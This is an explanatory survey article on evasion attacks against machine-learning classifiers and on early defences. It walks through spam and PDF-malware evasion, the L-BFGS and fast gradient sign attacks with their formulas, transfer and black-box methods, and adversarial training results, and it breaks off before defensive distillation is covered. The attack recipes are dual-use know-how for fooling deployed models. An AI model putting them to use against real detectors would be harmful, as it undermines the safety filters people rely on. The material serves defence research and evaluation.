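# Adversarial training and defensive distillation as defences against evasion attacks

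## What an evasion attack is and how a defence is measured

An evasion attack alters an input so that a trained machine-learning model gets it wrong, without changing the model itself. An input altered slightly and deliberately so that a model misclassifies it is called an adversarial example. For instance, an attacker might change a few pixels in an image of a handwritten 3 so that a digit classifier labels it a 7, even though any person would still read it as a 3.

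Adversarial training and defensive distillation are two early defences against evasion attacks, dating from 2013 and 2015, and both change how a network learns. Adversarial training adds adversarial examples with correct labels to the training data. Defensive distillation trains a second network on the output probabilities of a first one. In 2016, attacks that accounted for how distillation worked overcame its reported protection. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) still list a stronger form of adversarial training among the few resilient defences. They place evasion at the deployment stage, after training, and contrast it with poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data or the model itself.

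### Spam and malware filters

Evasion attacks are older than deep learning. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, date the research field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few chosen changes to a spam email could get it past a linear filter and leave it readable. They assumed the attacker knew the filter completely. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, instead assumed an attacker who could only send messages and see which ones the filter blocked.

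Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 Hotmail messages that the recipients had labelled by hand. Their algorithm started from a legitimate email and moved it step by step towards a given spam message, for as long as the filter still let it through. Each word added or obscured cost one unit, and the target was the cheapest version that passed, whose cost they named the minimal adversarial cost. The median disguise took between 10 and 34 word changes, depending on the filter and the word list, and more than half the disguises came within 17% of the optimum. The attacker paid in queries, with medians from about 9,000 to 261,000. (These figures leave out the runs, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other, in which the search never found a starting point.)

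Malware detectors were also vulnerable to evasion. In *Evasion Attacks against Machine Learning at Test Time* (2013, posted online in 2017), Biggio, Corona and colleagues attacked classifiers that flag malicious PDF files by counting keywords. Deleting material from a PDF tends to corrupt it, so the attacker could only add keywords. A linear classifier almost always let the file through after the attacker added 5 to 10 keywords.

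### Logits, probabilities and gradients

An image classifier's input $x$ is a list of numbers, one per pixel for grey images and three per pixel for colour, usually on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). Most experiments on the two defences use one of three image collections. MNIST consists of handwritten digits at 28 by 28 grey pixels, so each image is a list of 784 numbers. CIFAR-10 has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2017, *Adversarial Examples*). ImageNet has larger photographs, and experimenters normally use the version with 1,000 classes.

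The network turns the list of pixels into one score per class. These scores are the logits, which Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, write as $Z(x)$, and they can be any real numbers. A last step, the softmax, converts them into probabilities that add up to 1:

$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_j e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

The class with the highest probability is the network's answer. Logits of 4, 2 and 1 become probabilities of about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. Multiplying the logits by ten, to 40, 20 and 10, keeps the classes in the same order but brings the top probability to within about two parts in a billion of 1. Defensive distillation divides the logits by a number called the temperature before converting them to probabilities.

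Training a network and attacking it both use the gradient of a loss function. The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is on an input with a known label. Its gradient lists how fast the loss changes as each adjustable quantity changes. The training algorithm keeps the images fixed, computes the gradient with respect to the weights, and changes the weights in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker keeps the weights fixed and computes the gradient with respect to the input instead. This gives the direction in which a small change to each pixel would raise the loss, and how steeply. The attacker then changes the pixels in those directions.

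In a linear classifier, $g(x) = w \cdot x + b$, the gradient with respect to the input is the weight vector $w$ for every input. This made the linear PDF detector easy to evade. Biggio and colleagues' procedure added the keyword with the most useful weight, usually /Linearized, until its count reached a ceiling, then moved on to the next. In a deep network the gradient varies with the input, so stronger attacks take many small steps and recompute it after each.

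### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any wrong label. A targeted attack must produce a particular wrong label, which is harder, and the difficulty depends on the label. Carlini and Wagner therefore attack every wrong class and report results for the easiest class (best case), the hardest (worst case) and one chosen at random (average case). Keeping only the result closest to the original input amounts to an untargeted attack.

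In a white-box attack the attacker knows the model's architecture and weights and can compute gradients directly. In a black-box attack the attacker can only query the model or train a similar one, but the attack can still be effective. If the model returns probabilities, the attacker can estimate the gradient by making small changes to the input and measuring how the probabilities change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary between two classes, and Vassilev and colleagues report that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. The attacker can also train a substitute model, craft adversarial examples against it, and use them on the real model, because examples made for one model often fool another (transferability). In the PDF experiments, attacks built on a substitute trained on just 100 files evaded the real detector only slightly less often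 than attacks with full knowledge.

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, defend white-box tests, which can look too harsh because few real attackers have the model's weights. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which is to assume that the adversary knows the whole design and to keep secret only something small and replaceable, such as a key. A model that withstands every attacker with full knowledge also withstands those with less, but the converse does not hold. A defence that works only while its design is secret is unlikely to last.

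### How large a change is

"Slightly altered" needs a number. Take a grey image of four by four pixels, every pixel at 0.5, and alter it in three ways:

| Change to the image | L0 | L2 | L-infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel brighter by 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Four pixels brighter by 0.25 each | 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| All sixteen pixels brighter by 0.125 each | 16 | 0.5 | 0.125 |

The L0 distance counts the pixels that differ. The L2 distance is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and is the same for each change in this example. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel. Of these changes, an attacker with an L0 budget of 2 could make only the one to a single pixel. An L-infinity budget of 0.2 would rule out that change but allow the faint brightening of the whole image.

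Shifting every pixel of an MNIST digit by 0.1 gives an L2 distance of 2.8, about the same as turning eight pixels from black to white. A budget in one distance is therefore a poor guide to a budget in another, and the relation between them also depends on image size.

Carlini and Wagner concede that none of these distances tracks human perception very well. For malware, resemblance doesn't matter, since the altered program only has to keep working. In *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, Eykholt and Ahmed (2024) argue that common assumptions in evasion research have encouraged attacks that map poorly to real systems, where a model is one small component among many. Some field evidence supports them. Vassilev and colleagues describe a study of 4,600 samples that a commercial detector of phishing pages had marked uncertain. The study identified 100 adversarial examples among them, which attackers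 had made by cropping, masking or blurring images, without using gradients.

Carlini and colleagues grant that small-distance attacks are a highly limited model of real threats. But they argue that a model which fails against these attacks will almost certainly fail against more realistic ones, so testing with them can still expose a bad defence. This limitation matters less for judging the two defences here, because their proponents stated their own results in terms of these distances.

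### Success rate, robust accuracy and distortion

Suppose a network labels 980 of 1,000 test images correctly, and an attack with a fixed budget finds adversarial examples for 700 of the 980. The attack success rate is 700 out of 980, or 71%. The robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network still classifies correctly under the attack, is 280 out of 1,000, or 28%. Authors count differently (some include images that the network misclassified before the attack), so the two figures need not add up to 100%. Both figures are meaningful only when reported with the attack, the distance and the budget, usually written $\epsilon$. An adversarial example that exceeds the budget stated by a defence's designers does not refute their claim.

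When a defence is tested against several attacks, an image should count as safe only if it survives all of them. If one attack fools 400 of the 980 images and another fools a different 400, robust accuracy is 58% against either attack alone but 18% against both.

A third measure drops the budget and asks how far the attacker has to go. Mean minimum distortion is the average, over test inputs, of the distance to the nearest adversarial example:

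$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\min_{x' :\, f(x') \neq y} D(x, x')\right]$$

Here $f(x')$ is the label the model gives to the altered input, $y$ is the correct label and $D$ is the chosen distance. Lowd and Meek's minimal adversarial cost applies the same idea to words instead of pixels. The average distance needs a success rate beside it, because averaging only over the images where the attack succeeds leaves out the difficult ones and makes the distance misleadingly small.

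Theorists often prefer a quantity that resembles what training minimises, the expected worst-case loss within the budget:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\max_{x' :\, D(x,x') \le \epsilon} L(f(x'), y)\right]$$

In this formula $f(x')$ stands for the model's full output and $L$ for the loss.

Testing a defence at a single attack budget can also be misleading. Biggio and Roli recommend plotting accuracy against attack strength. They show two hypothetical classifiers whose curves cross because the one that is more accurate on unaltered data loses accuracy faster as the attack gets stronger. Carlini and colleagues also want accuracy on unaltered inputs reported alongside any robustness figure, because a defence that severely reduces it may be useless where attacks are rare.

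### Why a failed attack proves little

True robust accuracy for a given budget is the accuracy a network would keep against a perfect attacker. Researchers usually cannot compute it for networks of realistic size, so they run an attack and measure accuracy under that attack. A success proves that an adversarial example exists for that input, but a failure may mean either that none exists within the budget or that the search missed it. Accuracy under an attack is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a weak attack gives a bound too high to be useful. Likewise, the distance at which an attack succeeds is an upper bound on the minimum distortion.

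Random testing is a particularly weak way to search for failures. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion, for which a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

The 2013 PDF experiments contain an early case of a search that went wrong. Neural networks at first looked much sturdier than the other classifiers against the gradient attack. Biggio and colleagues traced this to flat regions in the networks' output. For a network with output $g$ between 0 and 1, the gradient with respect to the input contains the factor $g(1-g)$, which is about 0.001 when $g$ is 0.999, so for most malicious files the attack stopped after a few steps. They then added a term that drew each file towards regions dense with legitimate files, and evasion became markedly more successful. The networks were as vulnerable before as after. (When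 a defence makes gradients useless in this way while adversarial examples remain nearby, the term is gradient masking.)

A lower bound on robustness needs a proof that covers every possible alteration within the budget. If a proof guarantees that 40% of the test images will be classified correctly, and the best attack leaves 65% correctly classified, the true robust accuracy is between 40% and 65%. Such proofs are hard to obtain. Carlini and colleagues noted in 2019 that verifying even modestly sized networks was often computationally intractable, and in 2025 Vassilev and colleagues still listed heavy computation and poor scaling among the limits of formal verification. A proof of this kind also holds only for the specific images it covers, not for new ones.

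The evidence for adversarial training and defensive distillation consists mostly of failed attacks, so it is only as strong as those attacks. Carlini and colleagues call for adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the particular defence, because existing attacks with default settings are tuned to older defences. They also propose sanity checks. Multi-step attacks should beat single-step ones, attacks with access to gradients should beat those without, and the success rate should climb to 100% as the perturbation budget grows. For instance, if pixels range from 0 to 1, an L-infinity budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every image the same uniform grey, so accuracy well above chance at that budget points to a broken attack.

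*Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) reports that the robustness of 13 defences published after these guidelines was still overestimated. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) proposes a more mechanical check, in which the evaluator modifies the defence so that it is certain to have adversarial examples, then runs the original attack on the modified version. If the attack finds none, its failure against the real defence is not evidence of robustness.

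## Szegedy et al., 2013: the first training on adversarial examples

The early evasion attacks on spam and PDF filters worked against fairly small models. At the end of 2013, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues showed in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* that barely visible changes to a photograph could also fool deep image classifiers. They found these changes with a general-purpose optimiser, and the altered images often fooled other networks too. They then fed adversarial examples back into the training of a small digit classifier. This experiment, which takes up only one paragraph of the paper, was the start of adversarial training.

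### The L-BFGS attack

Take an image $x$ with $m$ pixel values, a classifier $f$ that returns a label, and a wrong label $l$ that the attacker wants. The attacker looks for the change $r$ that solves this problem:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x+r) = l, \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

The first condition is that the network assigns the wrong label $l$, and the second is that the pixels stay in their valid range. The solution is the valid image closest to the original, in L2 distance, that the network labels $l$.

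The condition on the label is awkward for an optimiser, because a label jumps from one class to another and gives no gradient to follow. Szegedy and colleagues therefore replaced it with a penalty:

$$\text{minimise } c\,|r| + \text{loss}_f(x+r,\, l) \quad \text{subject to} \quad x+r \in [0,1]^m$$

Lowering the loss for the label $l$ moves the image towards the wrong class, while the constant $c$ sets how heavily distortion is penalised. If $c$ is very high, the optimiser leaves the image almost untouched, and the network still classifies it correctly. If $c$ is close to zero, the optimiser keeps lowering the loss until the network is confident in the wrong label, which changes the image more than necessary. The smallest successful change is found at about the highest $c$ for which the network still labels the altered image $l$.

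The attacker has to find $c$ by trial, solving the whole problem again for each value. Szegedy and colleagues describe a search for the minimum $c$ that works. That doesn't fit their own formula, where $c$ multiplies the distortion, but it would be right if the constant multiplied the loss. Tabacof and Valle (2015), in *Exploring the Space of Adversarial Images*, multiply the loss by the constant and explain the search. They start from a tiny value and double it until the attack succeeds. A constant of zero always fails, so the point where the attack starts to succeed must be between zero and the value they have reached. They try the midpoint, keep whichever half contains that point, and repeat until the interval is negligible.

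Each trial runs L-BFGS, an optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients and usually needs fewer steps than plain gradient descent. Szegedy and colleagues used a version that keeps each variable within upper and lower limits. Tabacof and Valle point out that such methods are practical here because the only variables are the pixels, 784 for an MNIST digit, whereas training a network can involve hundreds of millions of weights. The penalty method would find the exact minimum if the loss were convex (bowl-shaped, with no false low points), but neural networks don't have convex losses, so the result is only an approximation.

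The attack worked on every image and every network that Szegedy and colleagues tried. They made AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition, label a series of unrelated photographs as ostriches. The average distortion was 0.0065, measured as the L2 distance divided by the square root of the number of pixels so that images of different sizes can be compared.

On MNIST the changes were larger. Fooling a network with two hidden layers of 200 units took an average distortion of 0.065, equivalent to an L2 distance of about 1.8, or to turning three pixels from black to white. Bell (2024), in *A Geometric Framework for Adversarial Vulnerability in Machine Learning*, repeated the attack on a network of the same shape and got a mean of 0.089 over 900 examples, so the original figure is only a rough guide. Random Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 was larger than the adversarial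 change but caused no errors on the original network.

### Examples that fool other networks

Szegedy and colleagues next tested the adversarial examples for one network on others, all trained from scratch on the same MNIST images. The table gives the error rates for four of their six models. The 100-100-10 network has two hidden layers of 100 units each and ten outputs. The autoencoder model has a first layer of 400 units that learned to reconstruct images, with a classifier on top.

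| Images given to the network | Average distortion | Linear classifier | 100-100-10 | 200-200-10 | Autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Made for the linear classifier | 0.062 | 100% | 2% | 3.9% | 2.7% |
| Made for 100-100-10 | 0.058 | 28.9% | 100% | 6.6% | 2% |
| Made for 200-200-10 | 0.065 | 38.2% | 20.3% | 100% | 2.7% |
| Made for the autoencoder | 0.086 | 23.4% | 9.4% | 6.6% | 100% |
| Gaussian noise | 0.1 | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 0.8% |
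| Unaltered training images | 0 | 6.7% | 0% | 0% | 0.57% |

Adversarial examples transferred between models, but at uneven rates. Examples made for the larger network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, while examples made for the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Examples made for other models rarely fooled the autoencoder. Larger distortions transferred better. Fooling a linear classifier trained with a very strong penalty on large weights took a distortion of 0.14, and the resulting examples fooled the 100-100-10 network 48.1% of the time and the 200-200-10 network 47% of the time.

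Because all these networks had trained on the same images, they might still have learned the same quirks of that sample. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained two networks with different layer sizes, 100-100-10 and 123-456-10, on the first half, and another 100-100-10 network on the second. All three misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test images. The researchers then made adversarial versions of the test images.

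Examples made for the first 100-100-10 network fooled the other network trained on the same half of the data 26.2% of the time. They fooled the network trained on the second half only 5.9% of the time, compared with 2.4% for Gaussian noise of about the same size. The changes were the smallest that fooled the original network, so they moved each image only just across that network's decision boundary. When the researchers enlarged the changes to an average distortion of 0.1, keeping their direction, the error rates rose to 98% and 43%, respectively. Noise of that size gave a 2.7% error rate on the network trained on the second half.

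Overfitting to one training set can't explain the 43% error rate. If adversarial examples came from memorised quirks of a network's training images, a network trained on different images would have different weaknesses, and the examples should have raised its error rate only about as much as random noise. The training set still mattered, since the error rate was more than twice as high within the same half, and Szegedy and colleagues concede that the examples are considerably less effective across halves. The evidence would have been much weaker if the perturbations had not been enlarged. The measurements also all come from small MNIST networks without convolutional layers, and *Are Accuracy and Robustness Correlated?* (2016) reports relatively low transfer between deep convolutional networks on ImageNet when the perturbations are minimal.

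Szegedy and colleagues had no firm explanation for where adversarial examples come from. They suggested that the examples might be extremely improbable yet close to almost every image, much as rational numbers are scattered among the reals. Tabacof and Valle tested whether adversarial images are isolated points by adding random noise to them. If they were isolated, very slight noise should restore the correct label. But the noise had to be considerably stronger than the change that had produced the adversarial image before the wrong label disappeared completely. This finding fits the transfer results better than isolated points would, because an image well inside a region of wrong answers can stay misclassified by another network whose boundary is slightly different.

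### Training on a renewed pool

Szegedy and colleagues said they trained on adversarial examples because, if different networks share the same flaws, correcting those flaws might improve accuracy in general. Researchers were already enlarging their training sets with slightly deformed copies of images. Szegedy and colleagues considered this statistically inefficient, because the copies are highly correlated and come from the same distribution throughout training, regardless of what the network has learned.

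Szegedy et al. compared training on adversarial examples to hard-negative mining, a technique from computer vision. If a digit classifier gives a slanted 7 in the training set only a 10% probability of being a 7, hard-negative mining finds that image and others like it, gives them more weight, and trains the model for another round. Training on adversarial examples also alternates between finding inputs the current model gets wrong and training on them. But mining can only select from existing images, and there is little to select for a network like 100-100-10, which makes no errors on its training set. The L-BFGS attack creates new misclassified images by slightly changing ones that the network gets right.

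The experiment used a 100-100-10 network. Szegedy and colleagues kept a pool of adversarial examples and mixed it into the original training set throughout training. They continually replaced a random part of the pool with newly generated examples. This matters because each example exploits the network's weights at the time of the attack, and further training may already have corrected that error.

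Szegedy and colleagues saw an improvement only when they attacked the hidden layers as well as the input images. A digit entering this network becomes 100 numbers at the first hidden layer, another 100 at the second, and finally ten class scores. The attack can treat any of these lists of numbers as its input and look for a small change that produces a wrong label. The researchers generated such examples for the output of each layer and used them to train all the layers above. They kept a separate pool of examples for each layer and alternated between updating the pools and training the network. In their initial observations, examples at the higher layers were significantly more useful than those at the input or the lower layers.

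The resulting network had a test error below 1.2%. It was trained with weight decay, the penalty on large weights, but without dropout, which switches off random units during training so that the network can't rely on any one of them. A network of the same size reached 1.6% with weight decay alone and about 1.3% with carefully applied dropout. On MNIST's 10,000 test images, these rates correspond to fewer than 120 errors, about 160 and about 130, respectively.

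The gain over weight decay seems reliable. The gain over dropout is about ten images, close to the sampling error of about eleven for a test set of this size. Szegedy and colleagues call the experiments preliminary and report no variation across repeated runs.

Later work didn't clearly confirm the advantage of altering hidden layers. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, note that the 2013 network had sigmoid units, whose outputs stay between 0 and 1. In networks whose hidden units have no upper limit on their outputs, they found that training made the activations very large, so a fixed change became relatively tiny. Altering only the input usually worked better for those networks.

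### Clean test error, and the cost of each example

All three error rates were measured on unaltered test images. Szegedy and colleagues did not report a new attack on the retrained network, so we can't tell whether it had become harder to fool. Generalisation seems to have been their main interest. They also proposed a penalty on the maximum amount by which each layer can magnify a small change. This bears directly on resistance to attack, but they again hoped for lower generalisation error.

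The hidden-layer examples make the result even harder to interpret as a defence. An attacker can change a hidden layer only by changing the pixels, and some of the altered hidden values may not correspond to any possible image. Training on these examples could improve accuracy without preventing the attacks that are possible in practice.

In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, slides from a Carnegie Mellon reading group in November 2014, the speaker thought it unclear whether the training removed adversarial examples or just moved them. Finding out requires generating new adversarial examples against the trained network.

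Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, later ran such a test, using their own faster attack, which also looks for the smallest L2 change. They trained already trained MNIST networks for five more passes on adversarial images only, then attacked them again. The average change needed to fool the networks grew by about 50%, and the test error of their fully connected network was 1.5%, against 1.7% after the same extra training on clean images. So training on near-minimal adversarial images can bring some resistance, at least against the attack that produced them, but it did not eliminate adversarial examples.

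Szegedy and colleagues could hardly have run their experiment on a much larger scale, because L-BFGS was too slow. Each adversarial example requires solving an optimisation problem for every value of $c$ tried, and each step of each problem requires another gradient. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues timed the attack on a 2015 laptop at more than 2 seconds per example for a small fully connected MNIST network, and more than 50 seconds for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. At 2 seconds each, generating one adversarial example for each of the 60,000 MNIST training images would take over 33 hours, and the network's weights would keep changing in the meantime. Renewing only part of a pool of adversarial examples at a time spreads out this computation, but some of the examples used for training are then outdated.

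Goodfellow and colleagues write that nobody had shown this kind of training to beat dropout on a state-of-the-art benchmark, partly because it required so much computation. Their fast gradient sign method replaced the search with a single gradient step, which took about 10 milliseconds on the same small MNIST network.

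## Goodfellow et al., 2014: adversarial training with a one-step attack

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that neural networks are vulnerable to evasion attacks because they behave too much like linear models. If that is right, an attacker can use a single gradient to find a useful direction in which to change each pixel. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) is based on this idea.

### Many small changes that add up

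A linear classifier computes the score $w \cdot x + b$, so adding a change $\eta$ to the image moves the score by $w \cdot \eta$. If the attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$ (an L-infinity limit), they raise the score most by brightening every pixel with a positive weight by $\epsilon$ and darkening every pixel with a negative weight by $\epsilon$, which gives $\eta = \epsilon\,\text{sign}(w)$. Each pixel then adds $\epsilon |w_i|$ to the score, so with $n$ pixels and a mean absolute weight of $m$, the score rises by $\epsilon m n$.

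For an MNIST digit, $n$ is 784. If $m$ is 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.25, the score moves by $0.25 \times 0.1 \times 784 = 19.6$. In a two-class model that converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, a score of 9.2 means 99.99% confidence. Lowering it by 19.6 gives −10.4, and the probability of the correct class drops to about 0.003%. Random changes of the same size move the score far less because they mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 or −0.1 and each pixel moves up or down by 0.25 at random, the score typically shifts by only about 0.7.

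The limit on each pixel's change doesn't depend on the number of pixels, but the total effect on the score grows with that number. So in a large enough image, changes too small to see could add up to a different label. Goodfellow and colleagues compare this to "accidental steganography", because a faint pattern that matches the classifier's weights can affect the score more than much stronger signals that don't match them. Images with 8 bits per pixel discard anything below 1/255 of the brightness range, so changes smaller than that shouldn't affect a classifier's output. In the paper's best-known example, pixel changes of about that size altered the label that GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, gave to a photograph.

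On MNIST, Goodfellow et al. used a much larger $\epsilon$ of 0.25, which makes the perturbation easy to see. They argue this is acceptable because MNIST pixels essentially record ink or no ink, and people can still read the altered digits.

Although deep networks are nonlinear, their units behave almost linearly. A rectified linear unit passes positive numbers through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions. Designers tune even sigmoid units to operate mostly on the nearly straight middle part of their curve. This near-linearity makes networks easier to train, but Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that it also leaves them open to the attack that works on a linear model.

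### Deriving the fast gradient sign method

Write $J(\theta, x, y)$ for the loss of a network with weights $\theta$ on an image $x$ with label $y$, and $g$ for the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels. For a small change $\eta$, a first-order expansion gives

$$J(\theta, x+\eta, y) \approx J(\theta, x, y) + \eta \cdot g$$

The attacker wants to make $\eta \cdot g$ as large as possible while changing no pixel by more than $\epsilon$. Pixel $i$ contributes $\eta_i g_i$, and no pixel's change restricts any other's, so the attacker can choose each one separately. The largest possible contribution is $\epsilon |g_i|$, from moving the pixel by the full $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign. This gives the FGSM formula:

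$$x' = x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y))$$

For instance, if three pixels have gradients of 2, −0.5 and 0.1 and $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the attack changes them by +0.1, −0.1 and +0.1. The predicted rise in the loss is $0.1 \times (2 + 0.5 + 0.1) = 0.26$. The third pixel moves as far as the first despite its tiny gradient, because an L-infinity budget offers no reward for holding back. Under an L2 limit the best change would instead be proportional to the gradient, as Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, point out. Papernot, Faghri and colleagues (2018), in *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, describe a standard implementation of FGSM that can also clip the result to the valid pixel range. (The formula printed in their report lacks the sign function.)

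At $\epsilon = 0.25$, FGSM gave a shallow softmax classifier an error rate of 99.9% on MNIST. A maxout network misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. On rescaled CIFAR-10 images, a convolutional maxout network had an error rate of 87.15% at $\epsilon = 0.1$.

These results show that a linear approximation is good enough to fool ordinary networks. They don't show that it finds the worst change within the budget, since the gradient at the original image may be inaccurate farther away. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues tested the approximation on CIFAR-10 with changes of at most 0.5% of the pixel range. The average size of a network's gradients almost determined its vulnerability, regardless of how they had trained it. This strongly supports the approximation for very small changes, but Goodfellow et al.'s budget on MNIST was fifty times larger.

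### The exact worst case for logistic regression

FGSM needs no approximation for logistic regression, a linear model for two classes. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s. Its error rate was 1.6% on ordinary digits and 99% on FGSM examples with $\epsilon = 0.25$.

Give the two classes the labels $y = 1$ and $y = -1$. The model's loss on one image is

$$\log(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x + b)))$$

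The quantity $y(w \cdot x + b)$ is the margin. It is positive when the model is right, and it grows with the model's confidence. The most harmful change lowers the score of an image with label 1 and raises the score of an image with label −1, so it is $\eta = -\epsilon y\,\text{sign}(w)$. It reduces the margin by exactly $\epsilon\|w\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. The worst-case loss is therefore

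$$\log(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x + b) + \epsilon\|w\|_1))$$

Minimising this trains the model on the worst version of each image without having to construct it. Galloway, Tanay and Taylor (2018), in *Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay*, noticed that Goodfellow and colleagues had left the label out of the perturbation. As printed, the formula makes training harder on one class and easier on the other.

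The term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ looks like an L1 penalty, a common form of weight decay that adds a multiple of $\|w\|_1$ to the training loss:

$$\log(1 + \exp(-y(w \cdot x + b))) + \lambda\|w\|_1$$

Adversarial training and an L1 penalty both discourage large weights, but adversarial training puts the term $\epsilon\|w\|_1$ inside the logarithm of the loss. Suppose this term is 2. For an image exactly on the boundary, with a margin of 0, it raises the loss from 0.69 to 2.13. For an image with a margin of 10, it raises the loss from about 0.00005 to 0.0003. An L1 penalty of 2 would add 2 in both cases. Adversarial training therefore largely stops shrinking the weights once the model classifies an image with a large margin, while the L1 penalty continues to shrink them.

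With more than two classes, an L1 penalty overestimates the damage from an adversarial change even more. It treats each class's weight vector as if it could be attacked separately, but one change to the image usually can't line up with all of them at once. Goodfellow and colleagues report that maxout networks trained well on adversarial examples with $\epsilon$ at 0.25. With an L1 penalty on the first layer instead, even a coefficient of 0.0025 left the error on the training set above 5%. Smaller coefficients allowed training to succeed but did not improve the result.

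Galloway and colleagues object that this comparison rests on one figure from a network of unreported depth. They also doubt that the adversarial term fades in practice. It fades only for images that the model classifies correctly by a wide margin, and a large $\epsilon$ prevents such margins. When they trained the 3-versus-7 model on FGSM examples at 0.25, the term stayed active and the training loss kept rising as the weights shrank. The two penalties differ mathematically, but the practical advantage depends on $\epsilon$ being small compared with the gap between the classes.

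### The training objective

For deep networks there is no exact formula for the worst case, so Goodfellow and colleagues used FGSM examples in its place. Their objective is a weighted average of the loss on clean images and the loss on altered ones:

$$\tilde{J}(\theta, x, y) = \alpha J(\theta, x, y) + (1-\alpha)\, J(\theta,\; x + \epsilon\,\text{sign}(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)),\; y)$$

They set $\alpha$ to 0.5, which gives the two losses equal weight. This was their first guess, and it worked well enough that they didn't try other values. Training then repeats these steps:

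1. Take a batch of training images with their labels and compute the loss with the current weights.
2. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the pixels.
3. Move every pixel by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its gradient's sign.
4. Give the altered images the labels of the originals and compute the loss on them.
5. Average the two losses and adjust the weights to lower the average.

The next batch gets adversarial examples made with the new weights, so none are outdated, unlike many in the pools that Szegedy and colleagues kept. The extra computation is modest, since the clean images already require a gradient computation and the altered images require only one more. Each batch therefore takes roughly twice the work of ordinary training.

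In step 5 the training algorithm treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights would also change the attack. It can't account for this because the derivative of the sign function is zero almost everywhere and undefined at zero. Goodfellow and colleagues tried smoother attacks that avoid the problem, such as adding a multiple of the gradient itself. These improved the networks much less, perhaps because the resulting examples were easier to classify.

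Simon-Gabriel and colleagues show what the objective does when $\epsilon$ is small. By the first-order expansion, the loss on the altered image is about $J + \epsilon\|\nabla_x J\|_1$. Averaging this with the clean loss $J$ gives

$$\tilde{J} \approx J + \frac{\epsilon}{2}\|\nabla_x J\|_1$$

So FGSM training amounts to ordinary training with a penalty on steep gradients around the training images. In a linear model, steepness depends on the weights, which is why $\|w\|_1$ appeared in the formula for logistic regression. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also trained CIFAR-10 networks with the penalty directly. At the same clean accuracy, they were about as vulnerable as networks trained on adversarial examples.

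### Fewer errors on clean digits

Goodfellow and colleagues tested adversarial training on maxout networks with dropout, using a version of MNIST in which the network can't exploit the arrangement of the pixels. Adversarial training reduced the error on clean test images from 0.94% to 0.84%, or from 94 mistakes to 84 on 10,000 images. That difference is about the size of the sampling error.

Goodfellow et al. then enlarged the network from 240 to 1,600 units per layer. Without adversarial training, the larger network overfitted slightly and had a clean error of 1.14%. The error on clean validation images had levelled off while the error on adversarial ones was still changing, so they switched to using the adversarial error to choose the number of training passes. After retraining on all 60,000 images, four of five runs had a clean error of 0.77% and the other had 0.83%, for an average of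 0.782%.

With adversarial training, the larger network misclassified about 36 fewer images. That difference is well beyond sampling error, and all five runs agree closely, but part of it may only have undone the overfitting that came with the extra units. Compared with the smaller network without adversarial training, the reduction is 16 images. The average error was the best published result on this version of MNIST, though Goodfellow and colleagues call it statistically indistinguishable from the 0.79% of an earlier model. Still, this experiment gives better evidence than the 2013 one that adversarial training can improve accuracy in a network that already uses dropout.

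### Fewer errors on adversarial digits

Goodfellow and colleagues also attacked their trained networks, which Szegedy and colleagues had not reported doing. For comparison, they trained two networks with random noise instead of adversarial changes. For one, they randomly added $\epsilon$ to each pixel or subtracted it, and for the other, they changed each pixel by a random amount between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$.

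| Training | Error on FGSM examples | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Noise of exactly $\epsilon$ up or down | 86.2% | 97.3% |
| Noise between $-\epsilon$ and $\epsilon$ | 90.4% | 97.8% |
| Adversarial | 17.9% | 81.4% |

The noise controls show that disturbing images by this amount during training is not enough to make a network much more robust. The first kind of noise moves each pixel exactly as far as FGSM does and differs only in direction, but it barely helped. This result follows from the linearity argument. Random changes have an expected effect of zero on a linear score, so noisy images are seldom much harder to classify than clean ones, and some are easier.

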